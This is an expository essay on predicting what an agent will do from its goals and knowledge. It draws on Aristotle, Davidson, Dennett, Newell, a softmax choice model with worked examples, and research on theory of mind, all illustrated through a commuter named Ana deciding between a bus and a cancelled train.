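# Predicting what an agent will do from its goals and knowledge, and how wrong goals mislead

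## What it means to predict an action from goals and knowledge

Predicting an action from goals and knowledge means working out what an agent will do from what it wants and believes, without first finding out how it works inside. The agent can be a person, an animal, an organisation or a machine, and the observer is whoever makes the prediction. Most people use this method many times a day without having a name for it. Philosophers of mind, psychologists and computer scientists have each described it under different names.

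Ana normally takes the 8:05 train to work, but at breakfast she reads a notice that the railway has cancelled it. A bus that passes her office stops at the end of her street, and the station is ten minutes' walk in the opposite direction. If she wants to be at work by nine, she will take the bus. If it is her day off and she wants to meet a friend at the station café, she will walk to the station. She knows the same thing in both cases, so an observer who learns only that she has read the notice cannot predict which way she will turn at her front door.

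A goal is a state of affairs that an agent acts to bring about, such as being at work by nine or sitting in the café with a friend. An observer who treats Ana as having one of these goals attributes it to her, rightly or wrongly. Observers also attribute knowledge, which is usually easier to check. In *The Knowledge Level*, the computer scientist Allen Newell (1981) points out that an agent's knowledge concerns the world around it, and the observer can inspect much of that world directly. An observer can look up the railway's published cancellations, for example. Goals are internal to the agent, and there is no published record of what Ana wants to do this morning. Newell thought observers could still work out an agent's goals, because goals are fairly stable, show in behaviour, and can sometimes be put into words by human adults.

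### The practical syllogism

Aristotle, in *De Motu Animalium, Chapter 7*, asks why thinking sometimes leads to action and sometimes does not. He answers by comparing action with inference. Someone who grasps the two premises of a scientific argument at once grasps the conclusion. Action also has two premises, but its conclusion is something the agent does. Appetite supplies "I want to drink", perception supplies "this is drink", and the creature drinks. Aristotle describes one kind of premise as "of the good" and the other as "of the possible". On a working day, Ana's premise of the good is that she should be at work by nine, her premise of the possible is that the bus will get her there, and the conclusion is her getting on the bus.

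Three details of the chapter matter when using the scheme for prediction. First, the action follows only if nothing prevents it or compels the agent to do otherwise. If a locked front door stops Ana from leaving, the forecast fails, but this doesn't show that it was wrong about her goal or her knowledge. Second, agents skip obvious premises. A man who thinks walking is good for people does not stop to consider that he is a person, and Ana need not go through her reasoning before she leaves. Third, when a goal takes several steps, the agent begins with the first. If getting a coat requires one step, and that step requires an earlier one, the agent starts with the earlier one. An observer may therefore first see an action that looks remote from the goal, such as Ana searching a drawer for the travel card she needs to get to work.

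Later philosophers named this pattern the practical syllogism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025) notes that Aristotle did not use the expression, and argues against the traditional view that he was describing how people deliberate. It treats the syllogism as an analogy for how any self-moving animal starts to move when it has a desire and perceives something within reach that would satisfy it. Other scholars read the passage differently, but an observer doesn't need to settle the dispute to predict the action, which is the same whether Ana weighed her options or simply turned towards the bus stop.

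The modern version of the idea is the belief-desire explanation of action, which owes most to the American philosopher Donald Davidson. On his account, the primary reason for an action always consists of a pro-attitude (a want, in a broad sense) and a suitably related belief, and this reason is a cause of the action (Speaks 2004, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*). Davidson insisted that the reason is a cause because people have many reasons for acting as they do, and only one of them is the reason they acted (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Donald Herbert Davidson*).

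Predicting what Ana will do tomorrow depends on knowing why she took the bus this morning. She may enjoy the view from the top deck, which is a good reason to take the bus. If she took it for the view, she would take it again tomorrow. If she took it only to be at work by nine, she will go back to the 8:05 as soon as it runs.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Explanation usually starts from an action that has already happened. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, took the same materials, beliefs and desires, and laid out a procedure for saying what will happen next. He calls it the intentional stance and sets it beside two other ways of predicting things. From the physical stance one predicts from an object's material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance one ignores the material and assumes the object will do what its designer built it to do, which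 is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. With people neither is much use, because nobody has the physics or the blueprint. So the observer does the following:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out in the same way what desires it ought to have.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

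The "ought" is not a moral one. It means roughly "what a sensible agent in that position would believe or want".

An observer who treats Ana as rational starts by assuming that her beliefs are ideally rational: they don't contradict each other, and she believes whatever follows from them, at least where it bears on her situation. If she knows that the 8:05 is not running, the observer assumes she also knows there is no point in waiting on the platform for it. The observer credits her with less than this ideal when the facts require it.

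Dennett's rule for beliefs is to attribute to the agent all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience so far has made available. Exposure normally brings knowledge. A man who watched someone load a gun will struggle to persuade anyone that he did not know it was loaded. The rule covers only relevant truths because people take in only a fraction of what is in front of them. Dennett does not usually know the ratio of people in spectacles to people in trousers in a room he is in, although he could easily find out if it interested him. The second step therefore depends on the third, because the observer has to assume something about what Ana wants before he can say what she knows. A commuter who glances at a cancellation notice will take it in, but a woman on her day off may scroll past it.

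Nearly everyone wants a few basic things, including survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. An agent also wants whatever it believes will serve those ends. Ana wants to be at work by nine because she wants to keep her job. Observers learn of very specific desires mostly through speech. No one could guess that a diner wants a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of chilled white Burgundy until he orders it. Dennett cautions that language often makes people state their wishes more exactly than they hold them. Ana's message to her friend may name the café and the time, 8:15, when her goal is to see her friend. An observer who takes the message as the full statement of her goal will expect her to go home if the café is shut.

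With the stance, we can usually narrow down what an agent will do, but not predict every movement. In chess, Dennett says, a player usually has a great many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen worth considering. We can use the stance to identify those few moves even when we cannot tell which one the player will choose. Similarly, we can predict that Ana will take the bus, but not which seat she will take.

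Such coarse predictions take much less calculation than physical ones. Dennett imagines a Mrs Gardner answering the telephone in her kitchen. Her husband is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. A human listener predicts that a car will pull into the drive and two people will get out with a bottle in a bag. A Martian with perfect physics and no notion of beliefs or desires could reach the same prediction, but only by calculating what happens at every junction and in every near miss along the road. The listener can skip those calculations because the husband will adjust to whatever traffic he meets.

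In his *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), Dennett counts as an intentional system anything whose performance the strategy predicts, "whatever its innards". This seems to include far too much, a worry he had addressed earlier with the example of a lectern. An attribution of beliefs and desires has to yield a prediction the observer did not have without it. If the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, it will stay put, as a rational agent would. But everyone already knew that it would stay put, and Dennett chose the belief and the desire to fit. Someone who credits Ana with a wish to go to the station only after she has turned towards it has also chosen a desire to fit what they already knew.

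Critics have objected more strongly to the assumption of rationality. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, describes Dennett's rules as very rough and objects that we can't work out what a particular creature ought to believe or want from logic, decision theory, evolutionary biology or any other existing discipline. He would keep the everyday practice but drop the idealised rationality. Dennett partly agrees, conceding that the stance gives no stable answer about what people believe when they deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs. The objection is weaker against ordinary predictions like the one about Ana, where the reasoning takes one step and common sense fills in what the rules leave open. It also shows that an observer's view of what Ana ought to believe is, in practice, what he thinks he would believe in her place.

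### Knowledge and belief

Young and West (2018), in *Exploring the Reality of the Knowledge Level*, compare Dennett's stance with Newell's theory and find that both use the same method. Newell's version uses a principle of rationality, by which an agent selects an action it knows will lead to one of its goals. The obvious difference is that Dennett writes of beliefs where Newell writes of knowledge. Young and West read Newell's "knowledge" as belief. His definition allows this because it does not mention truth and counts as knowledge whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so as to compute its behaviour from the principle.

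Knowledge here means true beliefs that the agent can act on, while beliefs in general may be mistaken. (Philosophers generally require more of knowledge than truth, such as good grounds, but the difference rarely affects predictions of this kind.) What an agent tries to do depends on its beliefs, true or false, but whether it succeeds also depends on whether those beliefs are true. Suppose Ana believes that the bus leaves at 8:10, but the company has moved it to 8:00. We can still predict correctly that she will walk to the bus stop, but she probably won't be at work by nine.

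Dennett's rule is to assume by default that an agent's beliefs are true. He holds that a false belief always needs an explanation, and that the explanation consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, Ana has the wrong time because the old timetable is still on the wall of the bus shelter and she read it correctly. The default saves the observer a great deal of work, but it also makes it tempting to assume that the agent knows everything the observer knows. A neighbour who has seen the cancellation notice will tend to assume that Ana has seen it too.

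The observer also assumes that Ana can use anything she knows for any goal she has. This assumption is easy to miss because it looks harmless in the example. Ana read about the cancellation as a commuter, and the observer assumes she could use the same fact to warn her friend, who was coming in on that train.

### Three inferences

So far the observer has worked out Ana's action from her goal and knowledge, but observers also reason in other directions. In *'Obsessed with goals'*, the psychologists Csibra and Gergely (2007) distinguish "goal-to-action" inference, which is working out what action would achieve a given goal, from "action-to-goal" inference, which is working out what a given action is for. One of their examples also includes a third kind, in which the observer keeps the goal fixed and uses the action to work out what the person believes. An observer watches someone who seems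 to be making coffee and expects her to reach for the instant coffee, but she reaches for a box of tea bags. Perhaps she was making tea all along, and the observer should change the goal they attributed to her. Or perhaps she does want coffee and has a false belief about what is in the box.

All three inferences rest on one link between action, goal and knowledge. Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, had proposed a close relative of it, in which a principle of rational action connects an action, a goal state and the constraints of the situation. Their third term is the situation itself, where the intentional stance has the agent's view of it, and the two come to the same thing as long as the agent is well informed. Ana's morning, laid out in full, shows how the link works:

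| | Ana knows about the cancellation | Ana does not know |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to be at work by nine | takes the bus | walks to the station |
| She wants to meet her friend at the café | walks to the station | walks to the station |

The observer predicts her action by reading the entry in the row for her goal and the column for her knowledge. He can also infer her goal from the column and the entry. If she knows about the cancellation and walks to the station, she is going to the café. Similarly, he can infer her knowledge from the row and the entry. If she wants to be at work by nine and walks to the station, she has not seen the notice. He can use the same ten-minute walk to infer either her goal or her knowledge, but he has to assume the other first.

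Every inference about goals, knowledge and actions takes two of them as given to reach the third, so a mistake in what the observer assumes leads to a mistake in what he concludes. Suppose it is a working day and Ana has not looked at her phone. Her neighbour Ben, who has seen the notice and assumes that she has too, watches her set off for the station. He concludes that she has the day off and is meeting someone, so he predicts that she will stay at the station for an hour or so. Ten minutes later she reads the departure board and runs back towards the bus stop. If Ben still thinks she went to meet someone, he will probably decide that her friend has sent a message to cancel. He has now attributed to Ana a day off, an appointment and a message, none of which exists. Each step was reasonable given the one before, and his only original error was to assume that she had read the notice.

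Ben could tell from his failed prediction that something was wrong, but not which assumption to give up. The same difficulty arises in an everyday remark that Newell gives. Someone waiting at a restaurant says that his companion knows where the place is and promised to meet him there, and that he doesn't know why she hasn't arrived. She may have the wrong address, or she may have decided that she would rather not come. Or, as Aristotle's proviso allows, she may know the way and want to be there but be stuck on a stationary train.

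## How a predicted action is derived from goals and knowledge

*The Knowledge Level* gives several everyday examples, including the remark about the companion who has not reached the restaurant. In another, somebody is sure that a man will manage a repair because "he knows about cars". Newell tried to state the rule behind such predictions and to identify where it stops yielding them. He presented this work in an address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in August 1980 and published it in 1981 and 1982.

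### Newell's observer and agent

Engineers can describe a computer as circuits or as a program, and a programmer can predict what the program will do without knowing anything about the circuits. Newell proposed another level of description above the program, which includes only goals, knowledge and possible actions. He called it the knowledge level and applied it to people and some animals as well as machines.

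Newell describes a very simple agent with a body to act with, a store of knowledge and a set of goals. He deliberately set no limit on the store's size, ruled out forgetting, and gave no account of how the agent holds or retrieves what it knows, so that an observer needs no information about the agent's inner workings. The principle of rationality connects the three parts. Under this principle, the agent selects an action it knows will lead to one of its goals. The action doesn't have to be the best one available.

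The observer is also an agent, and some of his knowledge is about what the other agent knows. He has to keep that separate from what is true. In an example Newell takes from the computer scientist John McCarthy, Pat knows Mike's telephone number, which is also Mary's. If Pat dials Mike's number, an observer can conclude that Pat has dialled Mary's, but not that Pat knows Mary's number. Similarly, Ana's neighbour Ben has to remember that the railway has cancelled the 8:05 and, separately, whether Ana knows it.

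Ben can't do this by listing everything Ana knows. Newell argues that no such list would ever be complete, and he gives a chess position as an example. A good player could say, if it mattered, whether the queen can take the pawn now, next move, after the bishop moves, or once the rook has gone. An observer who credits a player with knowledge of the position therefore credits her with an unlimited number of facts. Newell thinks that in practice, we judge what an agent could know by what the observer can find out himself.

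Newell also uses this to explain why people who have no theory of how the mind works can predict others easily. The observer takes on the agent's goals, looks at the surroundings they share, and works out what he would do himself. Ben thinks about how he would get to Ana's office by nine without the 8:05, decides on the bus, and expects Ana to take it. He only has to remember that this is a forecast about Ana, not a plan for himself. Newell calls the method simulation and adds that it takes some skill, citing Jean Piaget's early work on egocentrism in children.

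### Several means and several goals

The principle often allows more than one action. Newell therefore treats selecting an action as putting it on a shortlist, and adds rules about what stays on the list. An impossible action can stay there as long as the agent doesn't know it is impossible. If roadworks have closed Ana's bus stop overnight without Ana knowing, the observer should still predict that she will set out for it.

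When several actions lead to the same goal, all of them are acceptable, a principle Newell calls the equipotence of acceptable actions. Suppose Ana wants to get to work by nine, and the bus, a taxi and a lift from Ben would each get her there on time. Her goal doesn't favor any of them, so an observer can predict only that she will take one of the three.

The agent's other goals shorten the list. Newell assumes that an agent would rather achieve two goals than one, so the observer lists the actions that serve each goal and keeps those on both lists. Ana wants to spend as little as possible, which rules out the taxi. If she also dislikes owing favours, only the bus remains. Very general goals, such as saving money or effort, often decide between actions in this way. They also explain why Ana walks to the station when she hasn't heard about the cancellation. She thinks the train and the bus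 would both get her to work, and the train is less trouble.

Sometimes no action appears on both lists. Ana can't be at work by nine and also meet her friend at the café at 8:15. If she puts work first because she needs her job to pay the rent, the principle still covers her choice, because she uses what she knows about a further goal to choose between the two. But if she just cares more about her friend than about being on time, the observer has to attribute that preference to her as an additional fact. Newell allows for such preferences by extending his idea of a goal. For actions with uncertain results, he points to decision theory, where an agent may weigh each result by its probability or choose the action whose worst result is least bad.

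### Where the rule gives no answer

Newell argues that no principle always determines the action, however many extensions of this kind are added. He adds that there may be no further fact that the agent or the observer could learn to determine it.

His example is Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?* A king catches his daughter's lover and puts him on trial in the arena, where he must open one of two identical doors. Behind one is a tiger. Behind the other is a beautiful woman, whom he will marry. The night before the trial, the princess learns what is behind each door. She also learns that the woman is her chief rival in beauty. At the trial, she signals her choice to her lover with a slight nod, and he goes straight to that door. Stockton ends by asking whether the woman or the tiger was behind it.

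An observer who knew everything the princess knew could not predict her choice. She knows exactly what each nod will bring about, but she wants her lover to live and not to marry her rival, and neither door achieves both. She could choose if she preferred one outcome to the other, but Newell sees no reason to assume that any higher principle supplies the preference. The dilemma, he writes, "belongs to the princess, not to the scientist". She did decide, but a description in terms of goals and knowledge need not include whatever in her produced the decision.

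Newell calls this radical incompleteness. A full description of a program and its inputs determines everything the program will do, but a full description of an agent's goals and knowledge often doesn't determine what the agent will do. He chose "radical" because whole ranges of behaviour may fall outside the description, many of them much more ordinary than the princess's choice. The knowledge level is a good guide to whether someone can find her bedroom in her own house, but a poor one to whether she will remember a telephone number she has just looked up, or what she will know about a new set of mathematical axioms after a few minutes' study. The behaviours it predicts poorly depend on memory and on time to think, which Newell's simple agent lacks.

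In daily life, people therefore combine goals and knowledge with a few rough facts about minds when they predict what someone will do. They allow for forgetting, stress, and conclusions the person hasn't stopped to draw. Newell calls this "man-in-the-street psychology". He considers the mixture untidy, but often better than predicting from goals and knowledge alone.

### Putting numbers on the prediction

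The shortlist has no way of expressing that Ana will probably take the bus. To say that, the observer needs numbers. He gives each outcome a utility, which states how much the agent wants it after subtracting any costs. The expected utility of an action a, written EU(a), is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is. An agent that always chose the action with the highest expected utility would be easy to predict, but people are less regular than that. A widely used formula makes better actions more probable without making them certain:

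P(a) = exp(β·EU(a)) / Σ exp(β·EU(a′))

Here P(a) is the probability that the agent does a, exp is the exponential function, and the sum runs over every action a′ available to the agent. The choice sharpness, β, measures how reliably the agent picks the action it considers best. When β is zero, all actions are equally probable, and as β grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1. Observers can also use the formula in reverse to infer goals from actions.

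Suppose that Ana's goal, whichever it is, is worth 10 to her. Taking the bus costs her 2, walking to the station costs 1, and staying at home is worth 0. Set β at 0.5. If she wants to be at work by nine and knows about the cancellation, the bus is worth 10 − 2 = 8. The station is worth −1, because she would walk there for nothing. The three exponentials are exp(4) = 54.6 for the bus, exp(−0.5) = 0.6 for the station and exp(0) = 1 for staying at home. They add up to 56.2, and 54.6 divided by 56.2 is 97%. The other cases work in the same way:

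| | Bus | Station | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants work, knows of the cancellation | utility 8, 97% | utility −1, 1% | utility 0, 2% |
| Wants work, does not know | utility 8, 37% | utility 9, 62% | utility 0, 1% |
| Wants the café | utility −2, 0.4% | utility 9, 98.5% | utility 0, 1.1% |

The prediction for the uninformed commuter is the least certain of the three, because the bus would also get her to work and is only one unit worse than she expects the train to be. The ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on β and the difference between their expected utilities. Here it is exp(0.5 × 1), or about 1.65 to 1. With a β of 2, the probability that she goes to the station would rise to 88%, and the probability that she takes the bus would fall to 12%.

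These percentages depend on numbers that Ben made up. If Ana's dislike of the bus is 4 instead of 2, the probability that she takes it after reading the notice falls only from 97% to 93%. But the probability that she walks to the station if she hasn't read the notice rises from 62% to 81%. Ben can therefore be confident about what Ana will do if she has read the notice, even with a poor estimate of how much she dislikes buses, but he needs a much better estimate if she hasn't.

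The formula also applies when the agent is uncertain. Suppose Ana has seen the notice but suspects that it is out of date, and gives the 8:05 a probability p of running. Going to the station is then worth 10p − 1 to her, which beats taking the bus only if she is more than 90% sure that the train will run. If she thinks the chances are even, the observer should put the probability that she takes the bus at 87%.

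A low β can mean that the agent is careless or that the observer has left something out. Ana may choose the bus on some mornings because she likes the view from the top deck. If Ben doesn't know this, her choices will look erratic to him, and he will need a lower β to fit them.

How Ben lists Ana's options also affects the prediction. Suppose two equally good buses stop at the end of her street within a few minutes of each other. If Ben enters them as separate actions, the predicted probability that the uninformed Ana takes a bus rises from 37% to 55%, although her wishes and beliefs haven't changed. He has to decide for himself to treat the two buses as one option.

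Newell had a more basic reservation about using utilities to fill every gap. An observer can always write down a complete set of preferences that fixes what an agent will choose in every possible situation. But such a set specifies the choices directly, so the prediction no longer depends on what the agent knows about the world. Newell thought this gave up on predicting actions from goals and knowledge. The criticism applies only partly to Ana's numbers, because the same value of 10 leads to different actions depending on what she knows. The princess's case is harder to defend. If an observer gives her lover's survival a higher number than her rival's defeat, the formula will predict that she chooses the lady, but the observer has only guessed her preference and written it down as a number.

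### How human observers do it

Researchers disagree about how Ben predicts what Ana will do when he sees her at her front door, though he doesn't calculate exponentials. Many psychologists think he uses a theory of minds, made up of general rules he has picked up, such as that people do what they believe will get them what they want. He applies these rules to Ana much as he would apply a rule about the weather. Others think he simulates her, as Newell described. He would then need few rules about minds, because he can try out her situation on his own mind.

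Or Ben may hardly think about her mind at all. Schurz and Perner (2015), in *An evaluation of neurocognitive models of theory of mind*, describe this kind of reasoning, which Perner calls teleology. The observer works out what the circumstances require and expects the agent to do it. In one task, people look at a cartoon of a prisoner who has broken the bars of his cell window and walked over to his bed, and they have to say what he will do next. The right answer is that he makes a rope out of the sheets. To answer correctly, they need to consider the window and the sheets, but not what the prisoner believes about either. In the same way, Ben can reason that someone has to be at the office by nine, that there is no train, and that the bus goes there.

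Gergely and Csibra's principle of rational action is their version of teleology for infants, and it also refers to the situation, not the agent's view of it. Clarke points out in *Goal Ascription for the A-rational* that leaving out beliefs doesn't make the reasoning any less open-ended. If Bob wants a biscuit, he will probably reach into the biscuit tin. If the tin is locked, he won't, unless there is a large hole in the back. One more fact, about either the tin or Bob's beliefs, can always change the prediction.

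The accounts differ in how they handle the case where Ana has not read the notice. Given the facts, she should take the bus, so simple teleology wrongly predicts that she will. Perner's solution, which he calls teleology-in-perspective, is for the observer to reason from the facts as Ana sees them. From her perspective, the 8:05 is running, so she should walk to the station. An observer with a theory of mind reaches the same prediction from the rule that people act on their beliefs. An observer who simulates her has to pretend that he has not seen the notice. If Ben wrongly predicts that Ana will take the bus, he may have attributed the wrong belief to her, let his own knowledge into the simulation, or failed to take up her perspective, depending on the account.

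Schurz and Perner looked for evidence in brain scans. They had already pooled the results of many imaging studies and sorted them into six kinds of task. Perner's account links teleology to the posterior superior temporal sulcus and perspective-taking to the neighbouring inferior parietal lobule. Stories like the prisoner's should therefore activate only the first of these regions, while stories about false beliefs should activate both. In one false-belief story, Emily, who knows nothing about cars, believes John when he tells her that his Ford is a Porsche. Judgements of character, such as whether "nervous" could describe David, should not activate the posterior superior temporal sulcus.

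The pooled results fitted all these predictions. However, Perner was assessing his own theory against results that he and Schurz already had. His theory also made no clear prediction about the teleology region for two of the six kinds of task. The pattern also does little to decide between theory and simulation. Emily is wrong about the car, so supporters of either would expect her story to require something that the prisoner's does not.

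Clarke doubts that observers always reason. He reports that experienced tennis players react to the direction of an opponent's serve within 127 milliseconds of the start of the movement. Recognising a single speech sound takes 125 to 167 milliseconds by one estimate, so the players seem to have no time to perceive the movement and then reason about it. He suggests that people identify some goals much as they perceive speech, but allows that the players may be responding to simpler cues in the movement. His evidence concerns actions that have already begun, so it has little bearing on a forecast that Ben makes while Ana is still at breakfast.

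### Ideal reasoners and ordinary mistakes

Stich also objects that an observer who assumes ideal rationality, as Dennett does, cannot describe people's mistakes. He imagines buying a drink at a lemonade stand from a neighbour's boy, who gives him two cents too little in change. Stich would assume straight away that the boy is not yet good at sums, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him. This conflicts with Dennett's claim that when a prediction fails, we first revise the beliefs or goals we have attributed, and only later question the agent's rationality.

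The gap between ideal and actual reasoning can also decide whether someone is to blame. Stich describes Oscar, a safety engineer who failed to stop an operation that led to an explosion. Oscar's data implied an equation that any competent engineer would have recognised as a sign of danger. But nobody could have known this at the time, because the theorem needed to derive the equation was not proved until six months after the accident. An ideally rational engineer would have believed the equation all along. We excuse Oscar because we don't expect people to see every consequence of what they know.

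Stich contrasts Oscar with Otto, whose job is to order an evacuation if a red light flashes. Otto has memorised the instruction, is paying attention and sees the light, but does nothing, and says afterwards that it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. In Otto's case we do what Dennett describes and look for a hidden motive or a missing belief. According to Stich, we treat the two men differently because we can imagine making Oscar's mistake but not Otto's. He concludes that observers judge other people by comparison with themselves and don't need an ideal. His view is close to simulation, and it explains why familiar errors are easy to describe while very strange ones leave us unsure what the person believes.

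Stich quotes and examines several answers from Dennett. One is that natural selection tends to produce creatures with true beliefs, so the ideal should not be far wrong. Stich replies that selection favours useful beliefs, and that false ones are sometimes more useful. An animal that falls ill after eating one berry may do well to avoid every berry that looks like it, including harmless ones.

Dennett was also unwilling to build error into the theory. He compared doing so to adding a rule to chess that a game is legal if it contains no more than k illegal moves. There would be no principled reason for choosing one value of k over another. He later conceded that people also rely on generalisations learned from experience, which sometimes correct a prediction based on rationality, but he insisted that these are "laid over" a framework of ideal rationality. Stich finds this position much better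 than the original one. The concession accounts for the lemonade stand, because anyone who has watched children do arithmetic knows to expect mistakes.

Like Dennett's imaginary chess rule, choice sharpness allows for some error but does not describe the kinds of error people make. On a working day when Ana has read the notice, walking to the station is worth −1 to her and staying at home is worth 0, so at any β above zero the formula makes her more likely to stay at home. Anyone who has set off out of habit for a train they knew was not running would expect her to be more likely to walk to the station.

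## The assumption that knowledge can be used for any purpose

Before Ben can predict whether Ana will take the bus, he has to decide whether she knows that the 8:05 train isn't running. In *Knowledge before Belief*, Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues reviewed studies of apes, monkeys, children and adults and concluded that Ben can judge what Ana knows without first asking what she believes, and that judging knowledge is easier than judging belief. Most research on such judgements since the late 1970s has concentrated on belief. On a view familiar to philosophers, Ben first works out that Ana believes the train isn't running, and then checks whether her belief is true and well founded.

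They don't count every true belief that an agent can act on as knowledge. Suppose John thinks he has a house key in his pocket. The key he is thinking of has fallen out, but his other jacket pocket holds a second key that he has forgotten about. His belief is true by luck, and it seems wrong to say that he knows it.

### Knowledge before belief

In one of the experiments in the review, rhesus monkeys watched a person see an object go into one of two boxes. If she then reached into the wrong box, the monkeys looked longer, which researchers take as a sign that the monkeys expected something else. In another version, the object moved to the other box while she was looking away, so she had a false belief about where it was. The monkeys then looked equally long whichever box she reached into, as if they had no expectation about where she would reach.

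*Actual Knowledge*, the team's reply to its commentators, describes an experiment that counts against one explanation of why false beliefs are hard, which is that the observer has to keep track of a view that conflicts with his own. Monkeys watched an experimenter see a piece of fruit go into a container, and then a screen blocked her view. While she couldn't see, either the fruit came out of the container and went back in, or the container came off the fruit and went back over it. Either way, the fruit ended up where she had last seen it, so her belief was true and didn't conflict with what the monkeys had seen. They expected her to reach for the fruit only when the container, not the fruit, had moved.

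Young children make a similar mistake. Maxi knows that his mother put his chocolate in the red cupboard. While he is out, his sister takes it, eats some, thinks about putting it in the green cupboard, and puts it back in the red one. Four- to six-year-olds fail to predict that Maxi will look in the red cupboard, although they have no trouble with ordinary cases of knowledge.

Children can usually judge who knows what at about three, but pass tests of false belief only at four or later. Even six-month-old infants take account of what an agent can see. If an agent reaches for one object rather than another, they expect her to choose the same one again, but not if the other object was hidden from her when she first reached. Adults, too, decide more quickly whether a character in a short text "knows" something than whether he "thinks" it. French speakers show the same pattern, although their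 word for "think" is more common than their word for "know".

The evidence about belief is less settled. Some experiments suggest that great apes can track others' false beliefs. Researchers disagree about infants because several attempts to repeat the main findings have failed. Phillips and colleagues argue that the ability to track knowledge still comes first, because even if infants can track beliefs, the evidence that they track knowledge is firmer and starts at an earlier age.

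### Predictions after "knows" and after "thinks"

People might find it easy to judge what others know but not use those judgments to predict what others will do. If Donald believes that it will rain and wants to stay dry, he will take his umbrella, and whether he also knows that it will rain seems to make no difference. Turri tested this in two online experiments, reported in *Knowledge Attributions and Behavioral Predictions*.

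In the first, 403 people in the United States read a story about Laurie, who is tracking a man called Josh. In one version, Josh turns into an alley and enters apartment 16E, and Laurie's view of the alley is either clear or blocked. Her partner then rings to ask where Josh is staying. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that Laurie will say he is in 16E, that she thinks he is, and that she knows he is. Turri used a regression to estimate how closely each factor went with the prediction when the others stayed fixed. The standardised weights were 0.53 for the knowledge rating, 0.36 for the belief rating and only 0.10 for whether Laurie had access to the information.

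The same people gave all three ratings together, so we can't tell whether they based their predictions on their judgements of knowledge or the other way round. The prediction was also about what Laurie would say, and Turri's earlier work found that people's views on when someone should assert something depend especially on whether she knows it. A story about answering a question may therefore favour knowledge more than a story about catching a bus would.

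The second experiment measured response times. Participants read, for example, that a woman is driving to her destination, that an intersection is coming up, and that she "thinks" or "knows" that her destination is to the south. They then saw the words "The woman will turn", followed a few seconds later by "south" or "north", and pressed a key as quickly as they could to say whether the sentence was correct. The 72 people whose answers Turri analysed took 915 milliseconds on average after "knows" and 972 after "thinks".

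This difference of 57 milliseconds is small, and it becomes less certain when slow answers are treated differently. In the main analysis, Turri removed answers that took more than four seconds, and the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was 0.5%. With a stricter rule for removing outliers, he reports 4.2%, but the statistic he gives, F(1, 71) = 3.07, normally corresponds to about 8%, which psychologists don't usually count as significant. When the prediction was right, people also made slightly more mistakes after "knows" (95.5% correct against 97.7%), so some of the extra speed may have come from taking less care. However, people were just as much faster when the prediction was wrong, and there they made no more mistakes.

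Turri considers the objection that belief comes in degrees, so someone who reads that the woman thinks her destination is to the south may stop to wonder how sure she is. He answers that this would give people a reason to rely on knowledge when they can, which could explain his result. He adds that knowledge comes in degrees too, since we say that one person knows something better than another.

### Knowledge the observer doesn't share

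Phillips and colleagues cite this research as evidence that people do use knowledge to predict actions. But they doubt that the ability to recognise knowledge evolved for that purpose, because it is badly suited to it. It doesn't help predict what mistaken agents will do, or where Maxi will look, even though how he came by his belief is irrelevant to that prediction. It also lets an observer recognise that someone knows something the observer doesn't. If a ball is in one of two boxes and you don't know which, learning that another person knows where it is won't tell you which box she will open.

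If you want a ball, you can watch someone who knows where it is. Phillips and colleagues think the ability to recognize what others know evolved for this kind of learning. In one experiment, chimpanzees and bonobos could see that a human competitor was watching someone hide food in one of two containers, but they couldn't see which one. When their turn came, they preferred the container the competitor had reached for.

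How well an observer can predict what someone will do depends heavily on whether the observer shares that person's knowledge. *Actual Knowledge* gives the example of someone who has written an exam and can predict quite well what the students who know the answers will put. Ben can likewise predict what Ana will do, because he has read the notice too. If a colleague of Ana's told him only that she knew how she was getting to work, he could predict very little. The argument about evolution is a hypothesis about where the ability came from, so Ben can still use the ability for prediction whenever he knows the relevant facts himself.

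Even then, he also needs to know what Ana wants. Jacob, in *How relevant to the psychology of mindreading is knowledge-first epistemology?*, makes this point against a related proposal by Phillips and the philosopher Aron Norby. In one example, Anne puts a banana in a box while Sally is away. Anne can expect Sally not to look for a banana there, whether or not Sally likes bananas. But if Sally had seen where it went, Anne would also have to know whether Sally wanted it.

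### Evans's rat

The any-purpose assumption is that an agent can use anything it knows to pursue any goal it has. Ben makes this assumption when he supposes that Ana could use the cancellation notice to warn her friend as well as to get to work. Newell's principle of rationality also relies on it.

The philosopher Gareth Evans thought that a state has to be available in this way to count as a belief at all. *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) explains Evans's example. A rat that has been ill after eating a poisonous food may avoid that food afterwards, and we might casually say that it believes the food is poisonous. A person who believes something is poisonous may also avoid it, but she may instead warn her family, or make sure they eat it. She may take a little more every day to build up resistance, take a lot to kill herself, or take just enough to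 get out of an obligation. Her belief is "at the service of" indefinitely many projects, while the rat's state leads only to avoidance.

Wright would take the rat's "belief" more seriously if, for example, the rat moved some of the food to where an aggressor usually feeds, kept its young away from the food, and put some in the experimenter's tea. If the rat does none of this, calling its state a belief adds nothing to the report that the food once made it ill and that it now avoids the food. The claim that Dennett's lectern wanted to stay where it was had the same fault.

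Evans used the example in an argument about language. Philosophers had tried to write down rules for deriving the meaning of every sentence in a language, and some thought that ordinary speakers must know these rules without realising it. Evans replied that speakers use the information only for speaking and understanding. In a passage quoted in *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), he adds that they could not draw on it for anything else they might want to do.

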